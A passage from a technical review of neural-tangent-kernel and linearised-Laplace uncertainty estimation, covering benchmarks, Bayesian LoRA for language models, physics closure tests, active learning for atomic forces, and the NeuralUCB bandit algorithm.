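| Energy | −2.40 | −1.65 | −2.48 | 0.15 | 102 | 0.27 |
| Naval | −2.55 | −1.76 | 25.3 | 0.30 | 97 | 130 |
| Power plant | −0.89 | −1.01 | 29.4 | 0.17 | 80 | 32 |
| Yacht | −1.56 | −2.03 | −2.73 | 0.16 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Protein | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 1,015 | 9.5 |
| Song | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 92 | 2,563 | 210 |

NUQLS had the lowest average NLL on two of the nine datasets, and the ensembles had the lowest on four. Linearised Laplace failed badly on two datasets. It uses the same kernel as NUQLS, so the difference must come from the noise level, the tuning or numerical error. NUQLS had the lowest calibration error, or tied for it, on six datasets. However, Wilson and colleagues chose its $\gamma$ to minimise that error on validation data and did not tune the ensembles this way.

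The times for NUQLS leave out training the original network. If we include that training, NUQLS can be at most about ten times as fast as an ensemble of ten similar networks. For LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, training the network took 257 seconds and NUQLS another 106, compared with 2,845 for the ensemble.

The next table gives more results for LeNet5, including results on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. Detection is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

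| Method | Calibration error, MNIST | Detection, MNIST | Calibration error, FashionMNIST | Detection, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.008 | 0.888 | 0.006 | 0.840 |
| NUQLS | 0.003 | 0.930 | 0.005 | 0.904 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.011 | 0.932 | 0.013 | 0.876 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.008 | 0.888 | 0.006 | 0.841 |

NUQLS matched or beat the ensemble on both measures, apart from a negligible difference in detection on MNIST. The last-layer version of Laplace, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, changed almost nothing.

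For larger networks, Wilson and colleagues measured the variance of the highest class probability across samples. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the median variance for NUQLS was essentially zero on correctly classified images and 0.178 on both misclassified and unfamiliar ones. For the ensemble, it was 0.120 on misclassified images and 0.106 on unfamiliar ones. This comparison favours NUQLS, because they used the CIFAR-10 test images as validation data. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, NUQLS had an NLL of 0.236, slightly worse than the 0.228 to 0.233 that earlier work reported for three approximations to linearised Laplace.

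### The size of the Jacobian

The matrix $J$ is usually too large to store. For the network from the beginning of the report, which has 2.8 million weights and ten outputs and was trained on 60,000 digits, $J$ has 600,000 rows and 1.7 trillion entries, or about 6.7 terabytes in 32-bit precision. The kernel matrix takes 1.4 terabytes and the weight-space matrix takes 31 terabytes.

Training a linear model can avoid this problem because it requires only products of $J$ and $J^\top$ with vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute a product with $J$ in one forward pass and a product with $J^\top$ in one backward pass, without forming the matrices. NUQLS used this approach on its largest regression dataset. On the smaller ones, $J$ fitted in memory, which partly explains the very short times.

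Another option is to simplify the curvature matrix. A diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) treats each layer separately and approximates its block of the matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the block from a trillion entries to two million.

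*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents *laplax*, an open-source JAX library that handles curvature entirely through matrix–vector products. It offers full, diagonal and low-rank versions of the curvature, but did not yet include KFAC when the paper was written. PyTorch already had a more comprehensive library.

### Last layers and a correction for the rest

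The most popular simplification, a Bayesian last layer, keeps only the gradients with respect to the final layer's weights. These gradients are the activations $\phi(x)$ of the last hidden layer, so the matrix has one row per neuron in that layer. The kernel omits the contribution of the earlier layers, which makes it the trained network's counterpart of the NNGP kernel. That contribution is itself a valid kernel, so omitting it can only lower the posterior variance, by the same argument that ordered the three variances for ensembles.

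In the two-weight network, if only $b$ is uncertain, one noiseless label at $x=1$ determines it, so the variance is zero everywhere. With both weights uncertain and $\gamma=1$, the variance at $x=3$ is 0.8.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, add some of the missing variance. They fit a matrix $A$ by least squares so that $A\phi(x)$ approximates the gradient with respect to all the earlier weights. The full gradient is then a linear function of $\phi(x)$, and for $\gamma=1$ the variance becomes

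$$v(x_*)=\phi_*^\top\Big(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\lambda}+(I+A^\top A)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\phi_*,$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the last-layer activations at the training inputs. Setting $A=0$ gives the ordinary last-layer formula. Since $I+A^\top A$ is at least as large as $I$, its inverse is at most $I$, and the corrected variance is never below the ordinary one.

With $r$ neurons in the last hidden layer, the main steps take on the order of $Nr^2+r^3$ operations, compared with $N^3+N^2P$ for the full kernel of a network with $P$ weights. Estimating the sums from $k$ randomly chosen examples reduces the first count to $kr^2+r^3$. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that the error from subsampling shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, with a bound that does not grow with the size of the full dataset. They report better calibration than ordinary last layers in regression, classification, detecting unfamiliar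 inputs and contextual bandits.

The correction has little effect once the data determine the last layer's weights, because $A$ appears only in the term that comes from the prior. In the two-weight network, where $A=0.5$, the variance at $x=3$ with $\lambda=0.1$ is 0.390 for the ordinary last layer, 0.392 with the correction and 1.27 for the full kernel. A last layer with a single neuron is an extreme case. Wide layers leave more directions undetermined, so the correction can have more effect there, but it still cannot represent uncertainty about features that the last layer doesn't have.

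### Choosing the prior scale

Every version of the method needs a value for $\gamma$, and without noise the variance is proportional to $\gamma^2$. For regression, Wilson and colleagues train the linear models once with $\gamma=0.01$ and then, without retraining, multiply the spread by the factor that gives the best calibration on validation data. For classification, they suggest the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the training loss of the linear models below that of the original network. Their values ranged from 0.01 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to 1 for LeNet5 on MNIST, a factor of 10,000 in variance.

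The marginal likelihood offers a choice without validation data. It is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, so it favours values of $\gamma$ that explain the data without allowing much else. Let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\hat\Theta_{XX}/\lambda$. Under the Laplace approximation, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on $\gamma$ is

$$-\frac{|\hat w|^2}{2\gamma^2}-\frac12\sum_i\log\big(1+\gamma^2\mu_i\big).$$

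The first term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights, and the second penalises a prior that is unnecessarily wide. Keeping $\hat w$ fixed and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma^2=\frac{|\hat w|^2}{N_{\text{eff}}},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\gamma^2\mu_i}{1+\gamma^2\mu_i}.$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the prior. If the squared length of the weights is 1,000 and the data determine 200 directions, the prior variance should be 1,000/200 = 5. The formula assumes that training has reached the peak of the posterior, which deep networks rarely do exactly.

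Weber and colleagues compared the two kinds of tuning on noisy samples of a sine wave, using a small tanh network. The table shows the NLL after tuning both the prior scale and the noise. In the last column, they put sampled weights into the original network instead of the linearised one.

| Curvature | Marginal likelihood | Tuned directly for NLL | Tuned for NLL, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
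| Last layer only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Full network | 0.90 | 0.51 | 3.44 |
| Low-rank | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2.87 |
| Diagonal | 2.24 | 2.58 | 2.50 |

Linearisation mattered far more than the choice of tuning method, except for the diagonal version, which was poor either way. Using the last layer alone worked best. This was a small demonstration on a one-dimensional problem, so it is weak evidence about large networks.

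The prior variance depends on how the size of the weights is distributed between layers, and no single $\gamma$ can remove this dependence. Take $f(x)=b\max(0,ax)$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the function unchanged. But if both weights start at 1, this raises the squared length of the gradient with respect to the weights at $x=1$ from 2 to 4.25, and the prior variance rises with it. In a deep network, the same rescaling is possible between each pair of neighbouring layers.

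### Language models

Work on large language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly restricts the calculation to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix and training only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable entries instead of 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies linearised Laplace to these added weights after fine-tuning. It computes the curvature at the fine-tuned weights, linearises the logits there, draws logits from the resulting Gaussian, and averages the predictions, as described in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for LoRA.

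Even this small set of weights requires approximations. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that Laplace-LoRA computes the curvature one layer at a time with KFAC. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the KFAC matrices still take so much memory that the method has to compress them further. The method also has to backpropagate through the model for every test input, which makes it slow.

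The prior scale matters here as well. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates it before any fine-tuning. If the two thin matrices have independent entries with variance $\sigma^2$ and the rank is $r$, the entries of their product are uncorrelated and have variance $r\sigma^4$. LoRA multiplies the product by $\alpha/r$, so each entry of the update has variance $\theta=\alpha^2\sigma^4/r$. To first order, the prior covariance between the model's outputs at two inputs is $\theta\,g(x)\cdot g(x')$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the matrix being updated. This is $\theta$ times the empirical NTK of the pretrained model, restricted to that matrix.

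The data show how large $\theta$ should be. Let $e_n$ be the difference between label $n$ and the pretrained model's prediction. Label noise is independent across examples, so for two different examples the average of $e_ne_m$ is about $\theta\,g_n\cdot g_m$. Fitting $\theta$ to all pairs by least squares gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}e_ne_m\,(g_n\cdot g_m)}{\sum_{n\ne m}(g_n\cdot g_m)^2}.$$

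The estimate $\hat\theta$ is large when examples that are similar under the kernel also have similar errors. With random projections of the gradients, the sums can be computed in one pass over the data. The prior precision $1/\sigma^2$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat\theta r}$, so quadrupling the rank halves the precision, and the same $\hat\theta$ works for every rank. On RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, this choice of precision gave better NLL and calibration than ordinary fine-tuning or choosing the scale by marginal likelihood.

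Other methods make the adapters Bayesian during training instead of afterwards. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts a sparse Gaussian process prior on the two thin matrices and samples new matrices for each prediction. The baselines in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) include Laplace, ensembles of separately fine-tuned adapters, and three variational methods.

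### How error bars shrink with data

The weight-space formula predicts how the error bars change as the dataset grows. Suppose that each example adds on average a curvature matrix with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $s_i$. Treating the kernel as fixed,

$$v(x_*)\approx\sum_i\frac{(j_*\cdot u_i)^2}{N s_i+1/\gamma^2}.$$

Each term stays near its prior value until $N$ reaches about $1/(\gamma^2s_i)$ and then falls like $1/N$. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) checked this for linearised Laplace with a small network on a two-class toy problem, using 5 to 500 training examples. The eigenvalues of the curvature grew in proportion to $N$, and the average variance approached the $1/N$ trend for every prior precision tested, from 0.001 to 1.

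They also measured epistemic uncertainty in image classifiers with other methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The uncertainty generally followed a power law in the number of examples, but the exponents varied unpredictably with the architecture and the training procedure. In one setting, which combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat minima, the uncertainty rose with more data. The CIFAR experiments used only four dataset sizes, from a quarter of the data to all of it, and that range is too narrow to establish a power law. The evidence is better for a small network on the toy problem, where they sampled the posterior at 12 dataset sizes from 100 to a million examples and found a clear power law.

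Laplace over LoRA weights gave uncertainties for the language model Phi-2 that did not change as the fine-tuning data grew. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the vast pretraining data had already saturated the uncertainty. The formula would also give flat uncertainties if the prior were narrow, or if the model were so confident that each example added little curvature, because every term would then stay near its prior value. An experiment with several prior scales could distinguish the two explanations.

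High confidence also hides uncertainty about the logit. For two classes, the variance of the predicted probability $p$ is about $(p(1-p))^2$ times the variance of the logit. At $p=0.99$ this factor is about 0.0001, so moderate uncertainty about the logit produces almost no variance in $p$.

The choice of the prior scale $\gamma$ matters little in directions that the data determine well, because the prior term in the same formula becomes negligible there. In directions with $s_i=0$, the variance is $\gamma^2(j_*\cdot u_i)^2$ however many examples there are. Inputs unlike the training data tend to have gradients in such directions, so the error bars depend most on $\gamma$ where they are most useful.

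### Dependence on one solution

Many different networks can fit the same data, and the linear models cover only those close to the one that was trained. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey concludes that methods covering several separate solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) raises a related objection, that the Laplace approximation is accurate near the trained weights but can be poor where the curvature is high.

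The two-weight network fails this way for inputs below $-1$. Its only neuron is switched off there, so both gradients are zero and the error bar is zero, no matter how far the input is from the data. A network trained from a different initialization might have a neuron that is active there and make a quite different prediction. In a network with many neurons, all of them are unlikely to be off at once, but the error bar still reflects only the features that this network happened to learn.

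Wilson and colleagues can reply that in their experiments, one network with linear samples often matched an ensemble of ten. The linear models all had the same features, so good results on these datasets did not require disagreement between separately learned features. However, most of the unfamiliar images came from other standard collections, which made the test fairly easy.

Applying NUQLS to each member of an ensemble and pooling the samples also addresses the objection directly. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, this separated correct predictions very well from wrong ones and from predictions on unfamiliar inputs, especially for a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. It takes more computation than the ensemble alone, so it loses the main practical advantage of starting from a single network.

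## Physics fits that compare networks, Gaussian processes and the NTK

In most benchmarks nobody knows the true function, so researchers can judge error bars only by averaging over many predictions. Physicists can test them more directly by choosing a known function, simulating the measurements a real experiment would make of it, fitting a model to the simulated data, and comparing the model's errors with its error bars. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali, 2026) applies this procedure, called a closure test, to Gaussian processes, neural networks and the empirical NTK.

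### Recovering a quark distribution from indirect data

Parton distributions describe how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. Elmer and colleagues studied a combination called the triplet distribution, $T_3(x)$. It is the density of up quarks and antiquarks minus that of down quarks and antiquarks, each carrying a fraction $x$ of the proton's momentum. Experiments measure $T_3$ indirectly, by scattering high-energy particles off protons and deuterons (nuclei of one proton and one neutron). The difference between the two results depends on $T_3$ alone, and each measured difference is a weighted average of $T_3$ over a range of $x$.

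Let $f$ be the vector of values of $xT_3$ at 50 grid points. The 248 measurements are

$$y=Wf+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,C),$$

where $W$ is a known matrix from particle theory and $C$ is the covariance of the experimental noise. The noise is correlated, because one miscalibrated instrument shifts many measurements together.

Recovering $f$ from $y$ is an inverse problem with no unique solution. If a measurement returns only the sum of two function values, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the measurement. Averaging also hides rapid wiggles in $f$, and the data barely constrain $f$ for $x$ below about 0.07 or above about 0.75. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, tried to invert the equation directly for the same 248 measurements, keeping only the directions in $f$ that the data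 constrain above some threshold. The inversion missed the true function when the threshold was strict, and recovered it with unstable error bars when the threshold was loose. Every workable method therefore needs a prior assumption about $f$.

### Three ways to form the error bar

Because the measurements depend linearly on $f$, a Gaussian process prior still gives an exact posterior. With prior mean $m$ and kernel matrix $K$ on the grid, it has mean and covariance

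$$m+KW^\top(WKW^\top+C)^{-1}(y-Wm),\qquad K-KW^\top(WKW^\top+C)^{-1}WK.$$

These are the usual formulas with $WKW^\top$ in place of the kernel matrix of the training inputs and $C$ in place of $\lambda I$. Elmer and colleagues used three standard kernel families. They sampled the kernel's settings from the posterior and then sampled one function per sample of the settings, so the error bars include uncertainty about the settings. *Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes for the Determination of Parton Distribution Functions* (2024) had already applied this method to $T_3$.

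The neural network fits used deep ensembles of 100 networks, each with three layers of 32 GELU neurons. If all the networks in an ensemble fit the same noisy dataset, they share its errors, and their scatter reflects only their different starting weights. The standard method in particle physics instead gives each network its own copy of the data with fresh noise added, as in He and colleagues' modified ensembles.

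For the NTK, they linearised a single network at its random initialisation, after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and after 5,000. Each time, they used the network's output as $m$ and its empirical NTK as $K$. Conditioning on the data gives a posterior, much like the linearised Laplace approximation, but the network doesn't need to have finished training.

The NTK posterior at a later epoch uses the data twice, because the network has already been fitted to them. Suppose we measure one number with noise of variance 1 and have a prior of variance 1. The posterior variance is 0.5, which is also the expected squared error of the posterior mean. If we first move the prior mean to the measured value, the posterior mean equals that value and its expected squared error is 1, but the formula still gives a posterior variance of 0.5. The error bars of the trained NTK therefore need testing.

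### Dependence on the training epoch

At random initialization, the NTK posterior fell well short of the peak of $T_3$. After 100 epochs it was much closer. Training to 5,000 epochs changed the mean only slightly but narrowed the error bars at values of $x$ outside the data.

Chiefa and colleagues had found in 2025 why an early kernel might fail. They trained networks with hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons on the same problem. Before training, the covariance of the outputs closely matched the infinite-width recursion, so the NNGP kernel was accurate even at this size. But the tangent kernel changed substantially for about the first 20,000 steps, then settled. Only a few of its eigenvalues were appreciable at the start, and some of the smaller ones grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. Once the kernel had settled, a handful of its eigenvectors were enough to reconstruct the true function.

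They also froze the kernel at different training steps and used each frozen kernel to train new random starting functions. A kernel frozen early could not bring these functions to the true function, but one frozen late brought them there faster than ordinary training because it already contained what the first network had learned. A wider network, with two layers of 100 neurons, took longer to settle.

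The 20,000 steps are not comparable with Elmer and colleagues' 100 epochs, because Chiefa and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, while Elmer and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimiser, with a learning rate fifty times as large. Elmer and colleagues did not check whether their kernel had settled.

### Testing the error bars against the truth

Let $e$ be the difference between a method's mean prediction for the 248 measurements and their true noise-free values. Elmer and colleagues compared $e$ with the predicted covariance $C_{\text{pred}}$ through the normalised bias,

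$$R_b=\sqrt{\frac1n\,e^\top C_{\text{pred}}^{+}\,e},$$

where $C_{\text{pred}}^{+}$ is the inverse restricted to the $n$ directions that contain 99.9% of the total predicted variance. A value near 1 means that the errors are about as large as the method predicts, and a value of 3 means that they are three times as large.

$R_b$ accounts for correlations between predictions. Suppose two predictions each have variance 1 and their predicted correlation is 0.9. If both are too high by 1, $R_b$ is 0.73. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, $R_b$ is 3.2, because opposite errors of that size are very unlikely under the predicted correlation. If the correlation were ignored, $R_b$ would be 1 in both cases.

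| Method | $R_b$ | $R_b$ ignoring correlations | Directions $n$ | 95% range if error bars are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, same noisy data | 2.84 | 3.13 | 11 | 0.58–1.42 |
| Networks, fresh noise for each | 0.74 | 0.59 | 7 | 0.48–1.52 |
| GP, RBF kernel | 1.08 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.31–1.69 |
| GP, Gibbs kernel | 0.86 | 0.53 | 6 | 0.43–1.57 |
| NTK at random start | 9.51 | 7.86 | 4 | 0.31–1.69 |
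| NTK after 5,000 epochs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 19 | 0.68–1.32 |

The NTK at random initialization is badly overconfident because its directions and random prior mean are poorly suited to the problem. The number of directions does not explain the failure, since the NTK and the RBF posterior both have only four with appreciable variance. After training, the NTK's error bars are, if anything, slightly too wide. The ensemble trained on a single noisy dataset is overconfident because the scatter among its members omits the effect of that noise.

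The test uses one simulated dataset, and Elmer and colleagues showed that another random seed visibly changes some of the fits. With so few directions, the test can rule out a large underestimate of the uncertainty but cannot confirm that the error bars are right. Elmer and colleagues also computed the NTK from a single network, so its error bars leave out the variation between kernels from different random initializations.

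The loss function also had a large effect on the error bars. Networks trained with mean squared error, which ignores the noise covariance, had the narrowest ones. A loss that learned a separate variance for every measurement gave very wide ones because it cannot represent correlated noise. The mean predictions for the measurements were similar under all the losses.

### Beyond the range of the data

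Most of the models multiply their output by $x^\alpha(1-x)^\beta$, which imposes the expected behaviour near $x=0$ and $x=1$. This factor improved the fits but largely determined the error bars at small $x$. At $x=0.001$ it multiplies the prior standard deviation by about 0.001 when $\alpha=1$ and by about 0.03 when $\alpha=0.5$. The GP's error bars therefore shrink to zero at small $x$, where there are no data, and do not cover the true function. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 barely affected the networks' fits within the data but substantially changed their predictions below $x=0.07$. In that region, the ensemble with fresh noise had the fastest-growing error bars, which covered the true function.

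Elmer and colleagues also inserted each fitted $T_3$ into predictions for HERA, an electron–proton collider whose data reach much smaller $x$, using simulated measurements and holding all other parton distributions fixed. On 159 electron-beam measurements, the NTK from the random start worsened the fit by 5.0 standard deviations, while every other method shifted it by less than one. On 254 positron-beam measurements, no method shifted it by more than 0.25. Because $T_3$ contributes little to these measurements, the test can detect a poor reconstruction but provides little information about the width of the error bars.

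### Choosing training data for atomic forces

Chemists simulate molecules with neural networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and they obtain the forces by differentiating the energy. The training labels come from expensive quantum calculations, so it pays to label the arrangements about which the network is most uncertain. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, measured this uncertainty with the empirical NTK of one trained network. For an arrangement $x$ with energy gradient $\phi(x)=\nabla_w E(x;w)$, the score is

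$$U(x)=\lambda\,\phi(x)^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad F=\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

This is the linearised Laplace variance with a prior variance of 1 for every weight. The network has 724,240 weights, so Ananth and Yue used a random projection to shorten each gradient to 512 numbers. They proved that a long enough projection changes $U+\lambda$ by at most a small factor, a guarantee like the one for Han and colleagues' sketches.

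Since the labels do not enter this formula, the method can update the score before the quantum calculations run. It selects the candidate $x'$ with the highest score and then lowers the score of every remaining candidate:

$$U_{\text{new}}(x)=U(x)-\frac{U(x,x')^2}{\lambda+U(x')},\qquad U(x,x')=\lambda\,\phi(x)^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x').$$

For example, with no training data and $\lambda=0.1$, three candidates with gradients $(2,0)$, $(1.9,0.1)$ and $(0,1)$ have scores of 4, 3.62 and 1. After the method selects $(2,0)$, the score of its near-duplicate $(1.9,0.1)$ falls to $3.62-3.8^2/4.1=0.10$, while the score of $(0,1)$ stays at 1. The method selects $(0,1)$ next, whereas a ranking by the original scores would select the near-duplicate. After choosing 50 arrangements in this way, Ananth and Yue obtained the labels and retrained the network, which also gave a new kernel.

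They compared the score with dropout, evidential learning (an extra output that predicts the network's own uncertainty), SWAG (which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last part of training) and the disagreement among three networks. In the next table, the first three columns of numbers are averages over four molecules from rMD17, a standard collection of simulated motions. Retention measures how well the score identifies the predictions to discard, where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. The last two columns give approximate force errors, in kcal/mol/Å, after 1,000 labels on Transition-1X, a collection of chemical reactions.

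| Method | Rank correlation with force error | Retention | Calibration error | Force error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNTK | 0.68 | 0.312 | 0.0125 | 1 | 2,423 |
| Three networks | 0.64 | 0.310 | 0.0153 | 4 | 6,225 |
| Dropout | 0.35 | 0.633 | 0.0105 | 6–7 | 2,289 |
| SWAG | 0.46 | 0.547 | 0.0476 | 6–7 | 2,393 |
| Evidential | 0.30 | 0.735 | 0.0238 | 11 | 1,127 |

AdaptNTK reached a force error of 4 with about 450 labels, while the three-network ensemble needed nearly 1,000. Dropout had the lowest calibration error but ranked predictions poorly. Ananth and Yue rescaled every score with two fitted numbers before measuring calibration, and rescaling can correct the overall size of the error bars without improving their ranking.

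Much of the gain in labelling came from the updates. Without them, the same NTK score ended at a force error of about 3 instead of 1.2, though it still beat the ensemble for most of the run. All the rival methods chose their batches from fixed scores, so they could pick near-duplicates. A fairer comparison would add a rule to these methods that spreads out the choices, and Ananth and Yue acknowledge that they did not test methods designed for diversity.

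Varga-Umbrich, Weller-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs*, combined the two ideas by using the posterior variance to shortlist candidates from a pool of about 200,000 and then applying a diversity rule, because variance alone tends to favour isolated outliers. They also built a kernel from the gradients of the forces, since the energy gradient measures uncertainty about forces only indirectly. A combined energy and force kernel gave the lowest errors on catalysts. The energy kernel alone worked best on chemical reaction datasets that include Transition-1X, which supports Ananth and Yue's choice for that dataset.

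### How the spread of an ensemble scales with data

An ensemble also shows how much a single network's test loss depends on its random initialization. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, studied how this spread in test loss changes as the training set grows. They used erf networks, for which every Gaussian integral in the kernel recursion can be evaluated exactly, so numerical integration error could not affect the comparison between finite and infinite width.

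For the infinite-width ensemble, let $b_i$ be the error of the ensemble's mean prediction at test input $i$ and $C_{ij}$ the covariance between the predictions at inputs $i$ and $j$, with $T$ test inputs in all. For a single output and half the mean squared error as the loss, their formulas simplify to

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_i\big(b_i^2+C_{ii}\big),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(C_{ij}^2+2\,b_ib_jC_{ij}\big),$$

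where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss. If more data shrink the squared errors $b_i^2$ and the covariances by the same factor, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shrink by that factor too, and their ratio stays the same. The ratio also depends on how many independent ways the networks can differ. If the mean prediction is perfect and the networks vary equally in $r$ independent directions, it is $\sqrt{2/r}$, or 10% for 200 directions.

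Elsharkawy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and simulated particle detector data. The detector data came from 100,000 electrons, each described by 22,885 energy readings, and the task was to predict each electron's energy. For each training-set size they trained 150 networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, which gives a sampling error in $\sigma$ of about 6% if the losses are roughly Gaussian.

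The mean loss fell as a power of the training-set size, with similar exponents at finite and infinite width. The ratio $\sigma/\mu$ was roughly constant for the finite networks. For the infinite networks on the image tasks, it levelled off only when the training set was large. The finite and infinite ratios were of the same order of magnitude but did not match closely. On CIFAR, the finite ratio rose sharply when the biases learned faster than the weights, which the infinite-width formula did not predict. With Adam on the detector data, the ratio was still flat but differed by more than a factor of two from its value under gradient descent.

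On the digits they also compared the infinite-width ensemble with the exact NNGP posterior. The mean losses agreed very closely, and at large training sizes the ratios differed by only a few percent, even though the ensemble's variance mixes two kernels. These results are averages over 10,000 test inputs, so the error bars at individual inputs could still differ.

### What makes these problems suitable for kernels

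The parton problem is close to ideal for a Gaussian process. The unknown function is smooth and has one input, and the measurements depend on it linearly, with Gaussian noise of known covariance. The posterior can therefore be computed exactly, and the largest matrix has only 248 rows. An ordinary RBF kernel gave the closest reconstruction, so the features learned by a network gave no clear advantage. A kernel from a random network failed even though the function had only one input.

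Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) extended their analysis to eight distributions and 2,968 simulated measurements in *The proton structure one mode at a time*. A few leading eigenvectors of the NTK were enough to reconstruct the true functions. Training fitted the remaining eigenvectors later, and these mostly added noise from the data, so early stopping acts as regularisation. Where the data gave little information, random initialisation contributed about as much uncertainty as measurement noise.

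Atomic energies are smooth functions of the atoms' positions but have many more inputs. For these energies, the kernel's features come from a trained network whose architecture respects physical symmetries, such as rotation. These features seem to need few dimensions, since shortening the gradients to 128 numbers instead of 2,048 did not worsen AdaptNTK's final force error, which stayed between 1.22 and 1.34.

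The inputs in the scaling study have hundreds or thousands of components, so low dimension cannot explain the agreement there. The networks used a smooth activation, squared loss and the NTK parametrisation, all of which suit the kernel formulas. At a width of 30, they were far too narrow for the infinite-width theorems to guarantee anything. The formulas predicted the trend with the amount of data better than the size of the spread.

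## Choosing actions with NTK uncertainty: neural bandits

The atomic-force methods use error bars to decide which calculation to run next. In a bandit problem, each choice also yields a reward, so error bars of the wrong size directly reduce the learner's total reward. Neural bandit methods predict rewards with a neural network, and several compute their error bars from the neural tangent kernel.

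### The upper-confidence rule

A contextual bandit problem runs for $T$ rounds. In each round $t$ the learner sees $K$ actions, each described by a feature vector $x_{t,a}$. It chooses one action $a_t$ and receives a noisy reward with mean $h(x_{t,a_t})$, where $h$ is an unknown function. It does not find out what the other actions would have paid. In web advertising, for example, the actions could be the available advertisements and the reward a click. The cumulative regret is the total shortfall from the best action $a_t^*$ in each round:

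$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h(x_{t,a_t^*})-h(x_{t,a_t})\big).$$

A learner that chooses at random loses about the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Choosing the action with the highest predicted reward can also fail, because the learner may never retry an action that it has underestimated. The upper-confidence rule avoids this by choosing the action with the largest value of

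$$f(x_{t,a})+\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x_{t,a}),$$

where $f$ is the prediction, $\sigma_t$ its standard deviation and $\beta_t$ the exploration factor. Suppose that one action has a prediction of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.50 and 0.20. With $\beta_t=0.01$ the scores are 0.6005 and 0.502, so the learner takes the first. With $\beta_t=1$ they are 0.65 and 0.70, and it tries the second. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the predictions no longer matter, and the learner always picks the action with the widest error bar.

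The rule has a short justification. Assume that every true mean lies within $\beta_t\sigma_t$ of its prediction. Writing $a^*$ for the best action and $a$ for the chosen one,

$$h(a^*)\le f(a^*)+\beta_t\sigma_t(a^*)\le f(a)+\beta_t\sigma_t(a)\le h(a)+2\beta_t\sigma_t(a),$$

so the regret in that round is at most $2\beta_t\sigma_t(a)$. Each trial also narrows the error bars of similar actions, which keeps the sum of these bounds small. The factor $\beta_t$ must therefore be large enough for the error bars to cover the truth, but any excess adds to the bound on the regret.

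### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019) applied this rule to neural networks in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, predicts rewards with a ReLU network of width $m$ and computes the error bar from the network's gradients $g(x)$ at its current weights:

$$\sigma_t^2(x)=\frac1m\,g(x)^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x),\qquad Z_t=\lambda I+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{t}g(x_{i,a_i})\,g(x_{i,a_i})^\top.$$

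Apart from a factor of $\lambda$, this is the linearised Laplace variance in its weight-space form, with the empirical NTK $g(x)\cdot g(x')/m$ as the prior covariance. However, the network changes during the run, so the gradients in the sum come from the networks of earlier rounds, while $g(x)$ comes from the current one. The training loss penalises distance from the starting weights, as in the kernel theory.

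Zhou and colleagues proved that the regret is at most of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and a term for how well the kernel suits the reward function. Here $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension,

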